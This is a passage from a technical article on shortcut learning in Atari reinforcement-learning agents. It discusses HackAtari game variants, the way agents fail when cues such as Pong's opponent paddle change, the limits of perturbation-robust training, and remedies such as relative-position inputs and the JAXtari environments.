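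The other two methods, PPO and IMPALA, choose actions with a separate policy network. PPO did about as badly as DQN in most games. IMPALA, which uses a larger network, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, but its score in Lazy Enemy fell only from 9 to 6. The close link between the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong therefore doesn't force every agent to depend heavily on that paddle. IMPALA was weaker than DQN at the original Pong, so its small loss isn't evidence that it had learned a better strategy overall.

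The human results come from 128 people, each of whom played only one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original followed by the variant, for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, and more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant had a different maze.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap between people and agents. Blüml and colleagues chose variants on which most agents did badly and they expected people to do well. People could also keep learning while they played the variant, but the networks' weights were fixed. No group spent the last 15 minutes on the original game, so we can't tell how much of the human improvement came from practice. The comparison also measures changes in score rather than skill. In Lazy Enemy, the people's average of −12 was only slightly better than the DQN's −15.

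### What a lower score can mean

The variants change different parts of the game, and only some of the failures suggest that the agent learned a shortcut. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to the top of the screen to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. Agents usually learn to punch the monkeys instead, which earns about 4.5 times as many points as the rescue, according to the HackAtari paper. The variant without enemies therefore removes the agent's main source of points.

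A monkey within reach is a causal variable in the original game, because removing it changes the reward for the same punch. An agent that relies on monkeys has therefore learned something true about how to score, even though the game's designers intended a different goal. Its collapse shows that it never learned the rescue, but not that it mistook a correlate of reward for a cause. The same problem arises in a variant of Seaquest that removes the enemies the agent shoots for points, where a DQN's score fell from 5,916 to 268.

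Recolouring the paddle and ball in Breakout changes how they look but not how the game works. When the bricks were recoloured instead, the DQN scored 144, compared with 123 in the original game. The contrast between the two changes suggests that the network depends on the ball and paddle, as it should, but recognises them partly by their shade of grey. The human comparison is less informative here because people saw the game in colour, and two colours that are easy to tell apart can become similar greys in the network's input.

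The stopped cars in Freeway are also unfamiliar, because a DQN's four stacked frames normally show traffic moving. But the lack of movement can't be the whole explanation, because M-DQN scored 40 in another variant that stops the cars at the edge, compared with 34 in the original game.

Some changes do little harm or even help, so the networks don't always fail when a frame differs from those in training. Removing the mountains in Star Gunner lowered DQN's score by only 14%, and freezing that game's flying enemies raised the score from 59,269 to 235,031. In a variant of Bowling that shifts the player, all four value-based agents scored within about four points of their results in the original game.

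Of these tests, Lazy Enemy gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut, because the objects keep their usual shades and the same shots can still win points.

### A cue that noise can't disturb

Robust training wouldn't necessarily prevent this failure. Suppose the opponent's paddle is 0.5 brighter than the background. A network could locate it by looking for pixels at least 0.25 brighter than the background. A perturbation that changes each pixel by less than 0.25 can't make a background pixel look like part of the paddle or vice versa, so the network's estimate of the paddle's height doesn't change. That limit is more than sixty times the 1/255 used in robust training.

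If the network then moves its own paddle to the height of the opponent's, no faint perturbation changes its greedy action. The SA-DQN penalty does not discourage this strategy as long as the greedy action's Q-value exceeds the others by a large enough margin. Bounds on the Q-values could correctly guarantee in every frame that such perturbations leave the action unchanged.

If we move the opponent's paddle in the game's memory and leave the ball alone, the same action still returns the ball. The opponent's paddle position is a robust cue, but it isn't a cause of the agent's success in returning the ball.

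Freezing the opponent can leave its paddle far from where it would otherwise be, which changes some pixels by 0.5, or about 128 grey levels. A guarantee for changes of one grey level doesn't cover such a frame. Robust training might even encourage the shortcut, since the opponent's paddle covers more pixels than the ball and doesn't flicker.

None of these experiments included a DQN trained to resist perturbations. Running an SA-DQN or RADIAL agent in Lazy Enemy would be a simple way to test whether such training removes the shortcut. If an agent that keeps a perfect score under small perturbations fell to about −15 there, its training would not have removed the shortcut.

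### Training that narrows the gap

The most direct remedy is to remove the misleading cue. Delfosse and colleagues took the opponent out of the list of objects given to their decision-tree agents and trained them again. The new agents played well both in the original game and with the opponent hidden. In the original game they scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use the opponent's position. Rewarding an agent for keeping its paddle close to the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent.

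Both remedies require someone to know which cue is misleading. Changing how the agent receives the picture is a more general approach. Blüml and colleagues tested PPO agents whose input showed the objects as masks, with the background removed. Two versions scored 18 and 19 in Pong and still scored 12 in Lazy Enemy, where a PPO agent using ordinary frames scored −15. The masks still included the opponent's paddle, so the damage can be reduced without hiding the cue. But the mask agents had trained on 40 million frames, a fifth as many as the ordinary agent, and the shorter training may have contributed to the difference.

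Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent each object's position relative to a chosen anchor, usually the player's character. If object $i$ is at position $p_i$ and the anchor is at $p_\psi$, the input is

$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_\psi.$$

An object five pixels to the player's right then produces the same numbers anywhere on the screen. With ordinary coordinates, the agent has to learn the right response separately for each location. The method treats an object's velocity the same way.

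They used PPO to train the same transformer network on 13 Atari games, with either ordinary coordinates or relative positions as input. Relative positions raised the typical score from 0.54 to 1.10, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. A PPO agent playing from pixels scored 0.69. On the HackAtari variants, the network with relative positions lost 4% of its score, while the one with ordinary coordinates lost 30%. Since only the coordinates differed, this is good evidence that dependence on screen position causes many of the failures.

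It is less clear that relative positions would stop an agent from following Pong's opponent. Positions in Pong are measured from the agent's own paddle, so the input contains the relative heights of both the ball and the opponent. In ordinary play these two heights are still almost the same, and the coordinates give the agent no reason to follow the ball rather than the opponent. The method also takes object positions from the console's memory, so it doesn't test whether a DQN could learn the same thing from pixels.

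Varying the opponent's behaviour during training would weaken the correlation itself, much as random shifts make screen position a less reliable cue. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) makes such experiments much easier by rewriting more than 45 Atari games so that an experimenter can change the rules directly. For instance, an experimenter can move the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions the original game doesn't keep in its editable memory. A PPO agent can train on 100 million steps of these games in under an hour on one graphics processor. PPO agents trained on the unmodified versions again tended to score lower when the games changed. To test the remedy for Pong, an experimenter could train a DQN against an opponent that sometimes stops following the ball, then measure whether moving the opponent's paddle still changes the difference between the Q-values for up and down.
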